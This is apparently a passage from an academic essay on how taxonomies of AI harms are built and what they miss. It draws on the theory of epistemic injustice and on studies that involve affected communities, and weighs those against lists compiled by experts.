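| Exoticism | Stereotyping social groups | Over-broad category | Ask for something that contradicts the stereotype | Images |
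| Cultural misappropriation | Cultural harms | Over-broad category | Show the output to people from several regions | Images, with similar errors in stories |
| Castelessness | Erasing social groups | Over-broad category | Compare an unlabelled person with each caste | Images |
| Implausible or clichéd stories | Cultural harms | Over-broad category; misframed if filed as false information | Have local readers mark whole stories | Text |
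| Misgendering | Denying people the opportunity to self-identify | None; missing from lists that compare only men and women | Check whether a model keeps to someone's pronouns | Text |
| Outing by linking records | Privacy violations | Misframed category, if privacy means keeping secrets | Check whether a model connects old and new names | Predicted by survey respondents |

By this comparison, the objection is largely right, because Shelby's taxonomy has a plausible place for every harm in the table. Ghosh could claim that taxonomies lacked his two harms partly because he analysed the pictures with a shorter list, by Dev and colleagues, of five representational harms: stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanisation, erasure and quality of service. Cultural misappropriation is not among them. DeepMind's lists of 2021 and 2022 explicitly exclude any harm that occurs only in pictures.

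A sub-type is enough when the broader heading already makes clear what is wrong and testers only need to know where to look. Exoticism meets this condition, and Ghosh calls it "a more pervasive form of stereotyping". An entry under stereotyping, with the suit and the saree as its example, would lead testers to the right prompt. Castelessness could likewise go under erasure if the entry explained the comparison with an unlabelled person.

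Listing a harm as a sub-type is not enough if the broader heading would lead a developer to the wrong remedy. If outing were a sub-type of gender bias, a developer might respond by linking everyone's records more accurately, which would make outing worse. Outing could be a sub-type of privacy, but only if the definition covered connecting facts that are already public. Cultural misappropriation would fit badly under stereotyping for a similar reason. The usual remedy for a stereotype is more variety, but a model that drew on more regional cuisines without keeping them apart would mix up their breakfast dishes even more.

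New names also make a list longer, and a general taxonomy can't have a heading for every local detail, such as each country's clothing, so it favours terms that apply in many places. "Exoticism" is one such term, since the same pattern appeared in pictures of Egyptians, Mexicans and Indigenous Americans. "Castelessness" would mean little to a tester in a country without caste, but "unmarked default" would cover both castelessness and the treatment of men as representative of people in general.

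## When people lack words for a harm, or have words that experts ignore

Ghosh found no adequate term for exoticism in existing taxonomies, although South Asian participants in an earlier study had already complained of it. A harm may be missing from a taxonomy because nobody has a word for it, or because it was written by people who don't use the word others have for it. Philosophers have argued about the difference between these two reasons since 2007, largely over the case of one woman who left her job at an American university.

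### A form with no suitable box

Carmita Wood worked in the nuclear physics department at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly harassed her. The strain damaged her health, and she quit. When she applied for unemployment benefit, the form asked why she had left, but none of the options fitted, so she could only give personal reasons. She later met with a group of women who compared their experiences and decided to call them "sexual harassment".

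The philosopher Miranda Fricker made Wood a central example in her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). She calls the problem hermeneutical injustice, in which a gap in a society's shared concepts puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of her experience. In Fricker's account, Wood was confused and isolated because neither she nor anyone else had a concept for what was happening to her. The gap was unfair because women had had less than their share of influence over the concepts everyone uses.

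Fricker also discusses Joe, the main character of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, who understands perfectly well that a religious fanatic is stalking him. He could explain this to almost anyone except the police, whose form has no box for it. *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* (Goetze, 2018) distinguishes his harm from Wood's. Wood, as Fricker describes her, can't gain knowledge of her own experience, while Joe can't pass his knowledge on. Goetze counts both as hermeneutical injustice because in each case an important experience makes no sense to someone at a crucial moment.

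Officials can also dismiss a complaint that they understand. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, give the example of Flint, Michigan, where residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling tap water after the city switched its supply to a polluted river. The authorities understood what the residents were describing but repeatedly dismissed them, so adding a category to a list of harms would have done little to help. Fricker calls this testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility.

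### Did Wood lack the concept?

In *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011), Rebecca Mason argues that Fricker mistakes the concepts of dominant groups for everyone's. People may understand their own experience and still not be heard, because those in power lack the concepts for it and ignore people who offer them. Gaile Pohlhaus calls this willful hermeneutical ignorance in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012). In *A Cautionary Tale* (2012), Dotson adds that people in this position can often explain their experience readily, but their listeners rely on biased concepts and don't take in the explanation.

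The evidence about Wood favours the critics. Berenstain's *White Feminist Gaslighting* cites transcripts of a hearing at which Wood called the professor a "dirty old man" and said he treated women as "second-class citizens". Wood may have worked out some of this after she left, but she complained to the professor's superior while she still worked there, which is hard to explain if she was as confused as Fricker supposed. Fricker relied on a memoir by Susan Brownmiller rather than Wood's own words.

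Berenstain also argues that Black women had analysed the practice long before the Cornell group named it. She quotes Mabel Lincoln, a domestic worker who described the harm and its cause without using the group's term. Lincoln told an interviewer that a woman doing other people's cooking and washing would be "called out of your name and asked out of your clothes", and added that most people take whatever they think they can get.

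In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, Fricker (2016) replies that by "shared" concepts she meant only those that almost anyone can use and expect others to understand. Feminists who already spoke of sexual harassment could therefore still suffer hermeneutical injustice when they had to explain themselves to an employer who didn't know the term. This lets her theory account for groups with their own concepts, but it doesn't show that she was right about Wood.

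Goetze distinguishes six situations according to who has the concept. He doesn't discuss AI taxonomies, but someone making one would need to do something different in each situation.

| Who has the concept | Example | What a list-maker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Wood, in Fricker's account | Find the harm and propose a name |
| Only the person affected | The last survivor of a culture, whose neighbours don't share its understanding of hunting | Record that person's term and its meaning |
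| A group to which the person doesn't belong | Wendy Sanford, who blamed herself for depression after childbirth until she went to a feminist meeting | Pass on the other group's term |
| The person's own group | Caribbean immigrants in Britain after the Second World War | Adopt the group's term |
| The person and another group, but not her own | Sanford, if she had tried to explain the idea to her conservative husband | Help the term reach her own group |
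| Many groups, but not some powerful people | The women's health movement, once much of the public had accepted its view of such depression | Put the term in documents that those people use |

The case of the Caribbean immigrants shows that a widely used concept can be the wrong one. Fricker quotes Mike and Trevor Phillips, who write that white Britons thought about whether to accept or reject the newcomers, while the immigrants already regarded themselves as British citizens. A survey asking immigrants how accepted they felt would have produced usable figures without covering their rights. A taxonomy of harms that included "lack of acceptance" as a category would have misframed the harm in the same way.

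### Two chatbot cases

An image generator can depict people with manners that are foreign to their own culture. Kay and colleagues discuss Midjourney pictures in which Native Americans and feudal Japanese warriors grin at the camera for a group selfie. A blogger had complained in 2023 that the model gave an American smile to people whose cultures express themselves differently.

Suppose nurses in a country with reserved manners use a chatbot to write to patients' relatives, and it makes every letter cheerful. The relatives begin to trust the nurses less. Each nurse thinks she has become worse at dealing with relatives, much as Sanford blamed herself for her depression, and none suspects the chatbot's tone. A researcher who compares the new letters with old ones could add "replacing local ways of expressing feeling" to a taxonomy. A nurse who read that heading might recognise her own problem,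 and the researcher would have given her words for it.

By contrast, the disabled people who questioned a chatbot about its stories suggested their own terms for what was wrong. A developer whose rating form lacks those terms needs to add them, and doesn't need a philosopher to coin new ones. Similarly, scholars of caste were using the word "castelessness" before Ghosh tested an image generator for it.

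To find out whether a group lacks a word for a harm or has one that experts ignore, a researcher can look at what its members said before any expert arrived, in forum posts, union newsletters, court statements and old complaints. If people had been using the same term for years, the experts overlooked it. If people describe similar trouble in unconnected ways and blame different causes, as the nurses do, they may well lack a shared concept. Wood's complaint to the professor's superior, for example, would count against the view that she had no idea what was happening.

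Failing to find a group's word for a harm is weaker evidence than finding one, because the group may keep its concepts to itself. Fricker cites an interview in which the writer Alice Walker recalled that her parents, in the segregated American South, talked about white people "as if they were the weather", something to live with and not to argue with. A search of white newspapers would not have found that idea. People may also stop explaining themselves because they expect nobody to understand, which Dotson calls testimonial smothering. A researcher would therefore have to talk to members of a group, and earn some trust, before concluding that they had no word for a harm.

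### Is it enough to ask the public?

If people sometimes lack words for what harms them, asking them which AI harms matter most will give an incomplete answer. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can report only the harms that they can put into words.
2. Some harms are hidden from the people who suffer them.
3. People notice other harms but have no shared name for them.
4. They will therefore report both kinds less often than they suffer them.
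5. So a taxonomy or ranking based only on what people say they care about will give these harms too little weight.

The second premise has the best support. Kay and colleagues describe a study in which Kazenwadel and Steinert asked GPT-3.5 in different languages how many people had died in particular airstrikes. For an attack on alleged members of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, the model gave lower numbers on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji (Northern Kurdish). For Israeli airstrikes, it gave higher numbers in Arabic than in Hebrew, and it was more likely to deny that one of the strikes had happened when asked in Hebrew.

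Someone who asks in only one language can't see this difference, which the researchers found by comparing answers across languages. Kay and colleagues argue that low figures help the attacking side discredit its critics, so some of the harm falls on the people under attack, who may never have used the model. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but anyone who sees only one version of a newer model's answer has the same difficulty.

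Harm to a society can also be hidden. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022) points out that discussions of privacy often focus on whether each user consented to share data. Yet widespread surveillance may also make people censor themselves and become less willing to campaign for change. Surveys can miss this harm because respondents can hardly report the effects of campaigns that never began.

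The first premise is too strong. Lincoln described sexual harassment without a name for it, and Reddit users described their grief for withdrawn chatbots before any taxonomy had a heading for it. People can do this when they answer an open question, but may not be able to when they can only tick boxes. A weaker premise is that people describe unnamed harms in different ways, so analysts have trouble recognising that several people are reporting the same harm. The argument still holds with this premise, but we should expect less under-reporting. Testimonial smothering would increase the expected amount again, because some people have the words and choose not to use them.

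The amount of under-reporting is unknown. Measuring it would require an independent count of the harms, which the philosophers don't provide. A hidden harm may also be trivial. The argument is therefore a reason for researchers to combine what people say with other evidence, but not to overrule them about which harms matter most.

It also applies to expert lists that draw on published work, such as the one by Shelby and colleagues. Experts who only compile what others have written have no advantage over the public here, but they gain one when they observe or measure something new, as the researchers did with the airstrikes.

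### A workshop to find new words

Metcalf, Moss and Singh (2023) argue in *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms* that our defence against algorithmic harms is "constrained by our collective ability to articulate what they look and ...". In their view, discussion of AI governance has concentrated on surveillance, bias and opacity, so the available remedies mostly address those.

Their research institute, Data & Society, had held an online workshop in March 2022 to widen the vocabulary. According to the institute's page on the event, *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms Workshop March 10-11, 2022*, researchers and advocates from around the world discussed fifteen unfinished papers. Participants followed what happens to people once an algorithm is in use, and identified neglected harms in medicine, child protection services and the natural environment. The organisers chose this approach over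 starting from problems such as privacy and unfairness, for which developers can most easily propose a technical solution. The title of one essay from the workshop, "Algorithmically Embodied Emissions", is a new phrase for a connection between algorithms and climate change.

The workshop is good evidence that experts can find harms when they don't start from the available fixes. But its participants were researchers and advocates, so it can't show that the people affected lacked words for those harms. A parent under investigation by a child protection service might have described the problem years earlier to a caseworker who wrote down something else.

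The experience of Wood's group gives some support to the claim that naming a harm helps people defend themselves. The women pressed for "sexual harassment" to enter common use, and later complainants could use a term that employers understood. People may also need someone to believe them, as in Flint. The authorities there had the vocabulary from the start, but the crisis gained national attention only after academics had found alarming levels of lead in the water.

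### Who checks the experts?

Giving survey respondents an expert list of harms to choose from can supply words they lack, but it will also influence what they say. A respondent who ticks "loss of critical thinking" may have recognised something from her own life, or may just find it plausible. Respondents will rarely mention harms that are not on the list, which will make the list seem complete. Asking an open question before showing the list would at least preserve people's own words.

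Experts may also be wrong about what other people understand. Fricker wanted listeners to take marginalised people seriously as sources of knowledge, yet she described Wood's state of mind without using Wood's testimony. Several later articles describe or imply that Wood was Black, although Berenstain reports that an entry in the 1940 census lists her as white. Dotson warns that people who try to identify this kind of exclusion can repeat it, and that warning applies to anyone who compiles a taxonomy on behalf of others.

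A researcher need not accept every term a group proposes. Goetze argues that good listeners admit that their own concepts may be inadequate, and try to understand the speaker's concepts before criticising them. Listeners can still reject those concepts afterwards. Members of a group may also disagree, as the disabled annotators of chatbot answers did about pity. If half the nurses liked the cheerful letters, a researcher who called the tone a harm would have to explain why the other half's view should decide the matter.

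### Epistemic injustice as a category of AI harm

Philosophers have also proposed that AI systems themselves contribute to these injustices. *Equity Bias* (2026) applies the term hermeneutical injustice to systems that lack the concepts to interpret marginalised people's experiences. Kay and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, divide the problem into four types. The last column of the table lists a suggested category from a standard taxonomy for each of their examples.

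| Type | Example | Likely standard heading |
|---|---|---|
| A model repeats prejudices that discredit a group | On request, ChatGPT wrote propaganda denying the abuse of Uyghurs in internment camps | Misinformation |
| People use a model to discredit a group | A guide on the forum 4chan explained how to make white-supremacist pictures with Bing Image Creator | Malicious use |
| A model misrepresents an experience because it lacks the cultural background | Midjourney put American smiles on people from other cultures | Representational harm |
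| A model gives some groups worse access to knowledge | GPT-3.5 gave different casualty figures in different languages | Quality-of-service harm |

The four types help correct a misframed category, but they don't reveal a missing one, because every example already fits plausibly under an existing heading. If an auditor files the Uyghur case under misinformation, she will check whether the statement is false and whether the model can be stopped from making it. She may not think about the former detainees, whose testimony becomes harder to believe each time someone publishes such a text. Auditors could ask, under several existing headings, whose word a model's output discredits. This would probably serve them better than a separate heading for epistemic injustice.

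The examples show that each type can occur, but not how often. The evidence for the American smile is one slideshow. The Uyghur text comes from a test in January 2023 in which NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ChatGPT to produce 100 known falsehoods. ChatGPT produced 80 of them, and a version based on GPT-4 produced all 100 two months later. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that this was a simulation, because the testers had asked for falsehoods.

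Kay and colleagues argue that the raters whose preferences developers use to adjust a model will miss a misrepresentation if they share the misunderstanding behind it. This is their most useful point for classification, and it is plausible, because someone who expects people to smile in photographs will see nothing wrong with a smiling Aztec. But the blogger did notice the problem, which suggests that the developer needed different raters more than it needed a new concept.

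### Can anyone verify a harm that has no name?

A sceptic could object that this argument lets experts add almost anything to a taxonomy. If the supposed victims say they are fine, the expert can answer that they lack the concepts to see what is wrong. No evidence could then count against the claim, and testers would waste time looking for harms that may not exist. The objection is serious because Fricker's account of Wood shows how easily a scholar can attribute confusion to someone else.

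Researchers can, however, measure effects before anyone names them. Wood fell ill and resigned while the form still had no box for the cause. Researchers could compare the airstrike figures without waiting for anyone to complain. But when a model gives two different death tolls for the same attack, at least one must be wrong, and the difference alone doesn't show which. Someone also has to argue that the error harms a particular group, and others can dispute that argument.

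Once researchers propose a name, the people concerned can judge whether it fits. But the nurses might agree with any description they hear, out of politeness or because it was suggested to them. To check for this, the researchers could describe the chatbot's real effect on letters and an equally plausible invented one, both to nurses who use the chatbot and to nurses who don't. If the chatbot's users recognised the real effect far more often than the invented one, and the other nurses didn't, that would be reasonable evidence that the description fits. If the users recognised both equally often, their agreement would be very weak evidence.

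The objection doesn't apply to harms people can already describe. The disabled participants could say what was wrong with the chatbot's stories, and a developer can check their testimony as it would anyone else's. Refusing to consider their complaints until they fit an official category would put the participants in Joe's position at the police station.

A taxonomy should leave out claims that neither a measurement nor the informed judgement of the people affected could ever contradict. Its makers can label a plausible but untested harm "anticipated", as DeepMind's team did in 2021. The effect on the nurses' letters would belong under that label until someone had compared the letters and talked to the nurses.

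## Building taxonomies with affected communities, and the case for experts

Researchers can involve affected communities in building a taxonomy in several ways. They can adapt an expert taxonomy to one sector, such as education. They can describe hypothetical situations and have people choose harms from an existing list. Or they can ask people what might go wrong without showing them a list, which gives participants the most freedom but leaves the researchers to sort the answers.

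### Reworking a list for schools

*Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (Kennedy and Vargas Campos, 2024) takes the term "vernacularization" from the legal anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. It describes how a community adopts an outside principle, such as a human right, and restates it in terms that fit local life. This differs from translation, in which specialists bring the community a finished doctrine.

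The procedure starts with a general taxonomy and an account of one sector's norms. Kennedy and Vargas Campos describe four norms of education. Pupils should be able to make mistakes safely in front of others. They accept a teacher's authority if the teacher uses it fairly, for example in marking. They learn partly by watching one another. The goal of education is to change pupils and society, not just to reproduce society as it is.

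The researchers then use these norms to reinterpret DeepMind's 2023 heading "misinformation harms", which concerns false or misleading information that gives people false beliefs. The heading becomes "accuracy, authenticity and treatment harms", which include weaker relationships between pupils and teachers and a loss of trust in teaching.

Suppose, for example, that a school's software gives low marks to good answers. An auditor working from the term "misinformation" would probably check what the software tells pupils about history or chemistry. The reworked version also covers systems that assess pupils' answers badly, and describes consequences such as a failed class, punishment at home or a strained relationship with the teacher. Kennedy and Vargas Campos expect people to blame the teacher for much of this, though the fault lies in the system.

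The new heading seems better for schools, but no pupils or teachers helped to write it. Kennedy and Vargas Campos say that communities must drive vernacularization, yet they took their four norms from educational theory and call the outcome "one plausible result". A parent who mainly wants her son to pass his exams might not recognise the fourth norm. The example therefore shows that thinking about one sector can make a heading more precise, but an expert could do that alone.

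### Choosing harms from a fixed list

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) propose a way to anticipate harms while developers can still change a design. The method starts with a field of use, five kinds of bias and the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. The team applied it to disease diagnosis and hiring. They used GPT-4 to suggest stakeholders, the people and organisations with a stake in each field, and kept four per field. They then used ChatGPT-4 to draft vignettes, which are short scenarios that illustrate a bias. Two fields, five biases and four stakeholders per field gave 40 combinations.

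The participants were 251 students from two European universities, most of them in computer science and similar subjects. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student read two vignettes and picked up to two harms that the system might cause the stakeholder. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions, and the team pooled its answers with the students'. The result is a matrix of stakeholders and biases. Each cell holds the harms that at least half of the respondents chose or, failing that, the most popular ones. This is part of the matrix for diagnosis:

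| Stakeholder | Training data that under-represents some patients | Use in a way the designers did not intend |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Diminished health and well-being (60%); opportunity loss (53%) | Diminished health and well-being (47%); alienation (42%) |
| Marginalised patient groups | Stereotyping (67%) | Stereotyping (42%) |
| Developer | Diminished health and well-being (67%) | Alienation, diminished health and well-being, loss of agency or control (44% each) |
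| Healthcare institution | Diminished health and well-being (50%) | Increased labour (50%) |

A developer choosing training data can see from the matrix whom a bad choice might hurt and how. But the study couldn't add harms to the expert list, because participants could choose only from it. The team had also removed Shelby's societal harms because they are hard to trace to a single design decision.

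The bottom row shows what a fixed list can hide. A hospital has no health or well-being to lose, so Tantalaki and colleagues interpret these answers as harm to its reputation, which has no heading in Shelby's taxonomy. The students may instead have meant harm to the hospital's patients. If they could have written in an answer, the team might have known which they meant, and might have found a missing category.

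The percentages are also rough, since only about 16 people judged each vignette. The team tested, separately for each of the eight stakeholders, whether the choice of harms depended on the kind of bias. The link was clear only for marginalised patient groups (p = 0.001). Four other stakeholders passed a lenient threshold of 0.10, without a correction for running several tests.

### Asking without a list

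In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruited in equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age groups. Participants read about an imaginary "Tech-X", similar to current generative AI, and a more capable version five to ten years away. They suggested uses for both and chose the one they thought would change most. They then described in their own words what could happen if someone misused the technology for that task or it worked badly, who would suffer and how severely. They also considered what would happen if nobody developed it. Three researchers drew up codes from about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4 applied them to the rest.

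Mun and colleagues report three harms that add to expert lists or make them more detailed: distrust of AI, distrust of institutions and stalled progress. One participant expected errors in a medical system to reduce trust in medical professionals. Distrust is only partly new, since the list by Solaiman and colleagues already had a category for trustworthiness. But an auditor could miss the victim in this example, a doctor who loses patients' trust because of software she may not have chosen.

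When asked about not developing a technology, participants described harms of going without it, which harm taxonomies usually have no place for. One participant wrote that immigrants would find it harder to get translation support. An auditor with only a list of harms from AI could record the withdrawal of a bad translation tool as pure gain. Participants' views on how harmful it would be to do without a technology were also a better predictor of whether they wanted it than their views on how harmful the technology was.

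The participants rarely mentioned environmental harm or the people who label data, both of which Solaiman's team had listed. Mun and colleagues conclude that lay people and experts complement each other. The evidence here fits that conclusion, because each group named harms the other had missed or described only generally.

Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked residents of EU countries to write stories of about 300 words on how generative AI could damage the news environment in five years' time. They collected 156 stories and kept 119, written by 35 news consumers, 41 content creators and 43 technology developers. They then sorted the impacts in the stories into themes.

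Only news consumers wrote about mental harm and growing tired of the media, only content creators wrote about the blurring of journalism and advertising, and only developers wrote about hacking. Most of these would fit under Shelby's sub-types, such as "information harms", so they work better as sub-types than as new categories. Still, they suggest that a list written by developers alone would have missed readers' fatigue with the media.

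A similar study in the United States, *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), analyzed 106 stories about personal chatbots. In 40 of them, a chatbot harmed individuals, for example through over-reliance or a loss of creativity or critical thinking. Chalkidis and Søgaard had found almost nothing about such harms in papers at leading AI conferences, so lay people's stories can draw attention to harms that specialists know about but seldom study. However, the stories are fiction and don't show how often these harms occur.

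### Consultation without power

Surveys like these may do little for the people who answer them. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing" and distinguish three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people improve a system by labelling pictures or clicking on links, often without pay or consent. Participation as consultation is a short project such as a workshop, after which experts may ignore what they heard. Participation as justice is a lasting partnership that benefits both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) compares these three kinds with Arnstein's "Ladder of Citizen Participation", which ranks political processes by how much power they give citizens.

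The surveys and story-writing studies were consultation, in which participants supplied the material but researchers chose the categories. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) did the same when it asked lay people who should act to prevent harms from AI in the media. Some named a company, such as Meta, or a branch of government, and the researchers merged these answers into broader groups. Merging makes the answers easier to count, but it turns a complaint about one company's decision into a remark about an industry. The disabled contributors to DisaBench had more power, because a category stayed only if they recognised the harm.

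Even a useful consultation can mainly benefit the company. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane and colleagues describe how large American companies adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office technology at lower cost. Users got a better product but were very unlikely to gain power through the process. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) also warns that companies can co-opt participatory work, and that including people is not the same as letting them participate.

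Birhane and colleagues also write that "to participate, requires knowing that one is participating". By that standard, the taxonomy that Rowe and colleagues built from Reddit posts is not participatory, even though it draws on users' own words. The users were complaining to one another, and presumably few expected a team of mostly Google researchers to build a taxonomy from their posts.

Mun's and Kieslich's teams paid their participants. At $9.67 an hour and a median of 25 minutes, the 295 people in Mun's survey cost roughly $1,200, excluding any fees and the researchers' time. A large AI company can't plausibly say it lacks the money to ask people. Lasting partnerships cost far more, and Sloane and colleagues point out that companies expect to bring a product to new places without adding such costs.

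### Whose voices, and whose ideas

A small group can easily end up speaking for a much larger one. In the ECHO study, students chose the harms to "marginalised patient groups", but the procedure didn't require any participant to belong to one. Of the 119 people whose stories Kieslich and colleagues analysed, 106 were white and 84 had at least a bachelor's degree. Recruiting more people through the same website wouldn't necessarily help. *My Future with My Chatbot* cites surveys in which the people most at risk from AI, such as those on low incomes, were the least likely to engage with it.

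Participants may also repeat what they have read or seen. In Mun's survey, 5.8% of the answers about misuse mentioned human extinction, a familiar subject of films and news reports. These participants may be right to worry, but they couldn't have learned about this risk from experience, so their answers aren't independent evidence for experts who share the worry.

The instructions can influence the answers too. Kieslich and colleagues told their writers that generative AI has problems with accuracy, attribution and bias, and all three appeared in the list of impacts. The writers might have thought of them anyway. Asking for people's own worries first would help, though some participants would have little to say. After people in a trial run struggled to imagine unfamiliar characters, the researchers reduced the guesswork by giving each group a main character from its own role.

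Language models may have written some of the answers, and a taxonomy that included those answers would partly reflect generated text instead of people's views of the harm that chatbots do. Kieslich and colleagues discarded 17 stories partly because they suspected that a language model had written them. In the chatbot study, the researchers confronted 16 writers with the same suspicion, and 14 withdrew without disputing it.

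### Action that does not wait for a list

People harmed by a system often act before anyone has classified the harm. DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024), in *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, collected 96 documented cases from research, news and social media, which contained 169 responses by people with no direct control over the system. They sorted the responses into nine types and three strategies:

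- **Protecting** people from harm within the system. Bangladeshi Facebook users who felt that moderators misunderstood them mixed Bengali and English letters in their posts.
- **Pressuring** those in control. After worldwide protests, British authorities replaced the A-level exam grades that an algorithm had produced with teachers' grades.
- **Strengthening** people's ability to do either. Food-delivery workers in China set up online groups to share ways of coping with the platforms.

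The students who protested didn't need to know whether an unfair grade was an allocative harm. The publicity probably helped them more than a better taxonomy would have.

People's efforts to protect themselves from algorithms can fall short. Some guests tried to correct Booking.com's hotel scores by changing the ratings they gave, but the system couldn't produce a score below 2.5. Pressure on companies can also fail or wear off. Uber and Lyft drivers raised fares by switching off their apps together, yet such companies still use algorithms to pay some drivers unfairly. DeVrio and colleagues did not try to measure how well each type of response works, and successful protests are more likely to leave a record.

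Workarounds are useful evidence for someone compiling a taxonomy. One person expected Google Images to show only heterosexual couples for "wedding", so she searched for "lesbian wedding" from the start. She avoided the bad results and had nothing to report to an incident database, but she still had to do extra work. A researcher could find such harms by asking people what they do differently because of a system. But researchers should get permission before publishing the answers, because a company that reads about a workaround may block it.

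### The case for expert-built lists

People who use the same system in different places need a way to compare what happens to them. Suppose clinics in thirty countries use the same diagnostic system, and each writes a list of its harms with patients. One list includes "nobody looks at me any more" and another "the doctor can't explain the result". Both may be good descriptions, but a health ministry couldn't tell from them whether the system does more harm in one country than in another. With shared headings, it could at least start counting the harms, and a developer would know what to test before selling the system in another country.

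Law needs the same stability. It is unfair to penalize a company for failing to check for a harm that nobody had defined when it released its product. If every community's list had equal legal standing, the company would face conflicting duties, or would choose the list on which its product did best. Kennedy and Vargas Campos think general taxonomies are too vague for particular sectors, but they call them "essential starting points" and accept that they have important uses in law and policy.

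Experts can also list a harm before it has any victims. DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy included help with making a new biohazard, which was then hypothetical. A team that listed only harms reported by affected communities would miss this one until an attack happened. Lay people can imagine disasters too, as Mun's survey shows, but it takes a biologist to say which step a model would have to make easier and how to test for it. Kieslich and colleagues cite research showing that experts' forecasts are biased, which is a good reason to consult other people alongside experts rather than instead of them.

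Some harms are visible only in statistics. Suppose that a hiring model rejects 30% of men and 36% of equally qualified women. Among 1,000 women, that means 60 extra rejections, but no rejected woman can tell whether hers was one of them. Comparing the results of 100 women with those of 100 men would not be enough, because chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the 6-point gap. With 1,000 in each group, the typical chance difference falls to about 2 points, and the gap is hard to attribute to chance. An auditor with access to the company's records could find it in an afternoon if she were working from a list of harms that included it.

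This is probably the strongest argument for expert-built lists, because asking more people how they feel about the model would not replace the calculation. But an auditor who never thinks of caste won't compare the model's results across castes. Non-professionals can sometimes do the calculation too. DeVrio and colleagues describe how Twitter users worked together to test the platform's image-cropping tool for racial bias, and Twitter changed how it used the tool.

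Finally, an expert list built from existing research makes no new demands on people who have already suffered. Kennedy and Vargas Campos warn that communities with bad experiences of research, such as undocumented immigrants, may not want to give researchers access. If a community has already described a harm clearly in print, asking its members to recount it again is hard to justify.

### Matching the remedy to the omission

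These arguments support having a shared list, access to data and specialist knowledge, but they don't require experts to write every heading alone. How much it helps to involve affected communities depends on why a harm is missing from the list.

| Kind of omission | Remedy | Main costs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared exclusion | Widen the scope or add a companion list | More sources and specialists, a longer list, new tests | DeepMind added annotators in 2023, but few evaluations covered them |
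| Missing category | Add a heading | Finding cases and checking that no old heading fits; older counts become harder to compare | Incident reports and Reddit posts have produced a few plausible additions |
| Over-broad category | Add local sub-types under a shared heading | Separate work with each community, and regular updates | DisaBench found harms that automatic filters missed; the education example had no participants |
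| Misframed category | Rewrite the heading with the people harmed | A lasting partnership, and time to settle disagreements | Mostly arguments and single examples |

Widening a taxonomy's scope needs the least participation from affected communities, because its makers already know what they left out. They may need specialists in labour or mining more than a survey, and the lay people in Mun's survey rarely mentioned data workers. The harder part is funding the tests afterwards.

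Open questions are more useful than a fixed list for finding missing categories, as the hospital's "health" example shows. The Reddit study showed that the cost of computing is not a serious obstacle. Most of the work is checking whether a proposed harm is new and real, and experts who know the older lists are well placed to do that.

Using local sub-types under shared general headings keeps much of what both communities and experts want. A school could record a wrongly marked essay as "unfair marking" under the general heading "misinformation". Teachers would know what to look for, and a regulator could still count the case with those from hospitals and banks. For this to work, the general heading must stay fixed and someone must maintain the sub-types as schools change. None of these studies compared testers who had local sub-types with testers who had only the general heading, so the benefit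 is likely but unmeasured.

That arrangement fails if the general heading misframes the harm. For instance, a "disability" sub-type under "classifier error" would only help a developer count the posts by disabled people that its toxicity filter wrongly blocks. To fix this, the developer would have to let the people whose posts were blocked help rename the heading, and accept a name less comfortable for the company.
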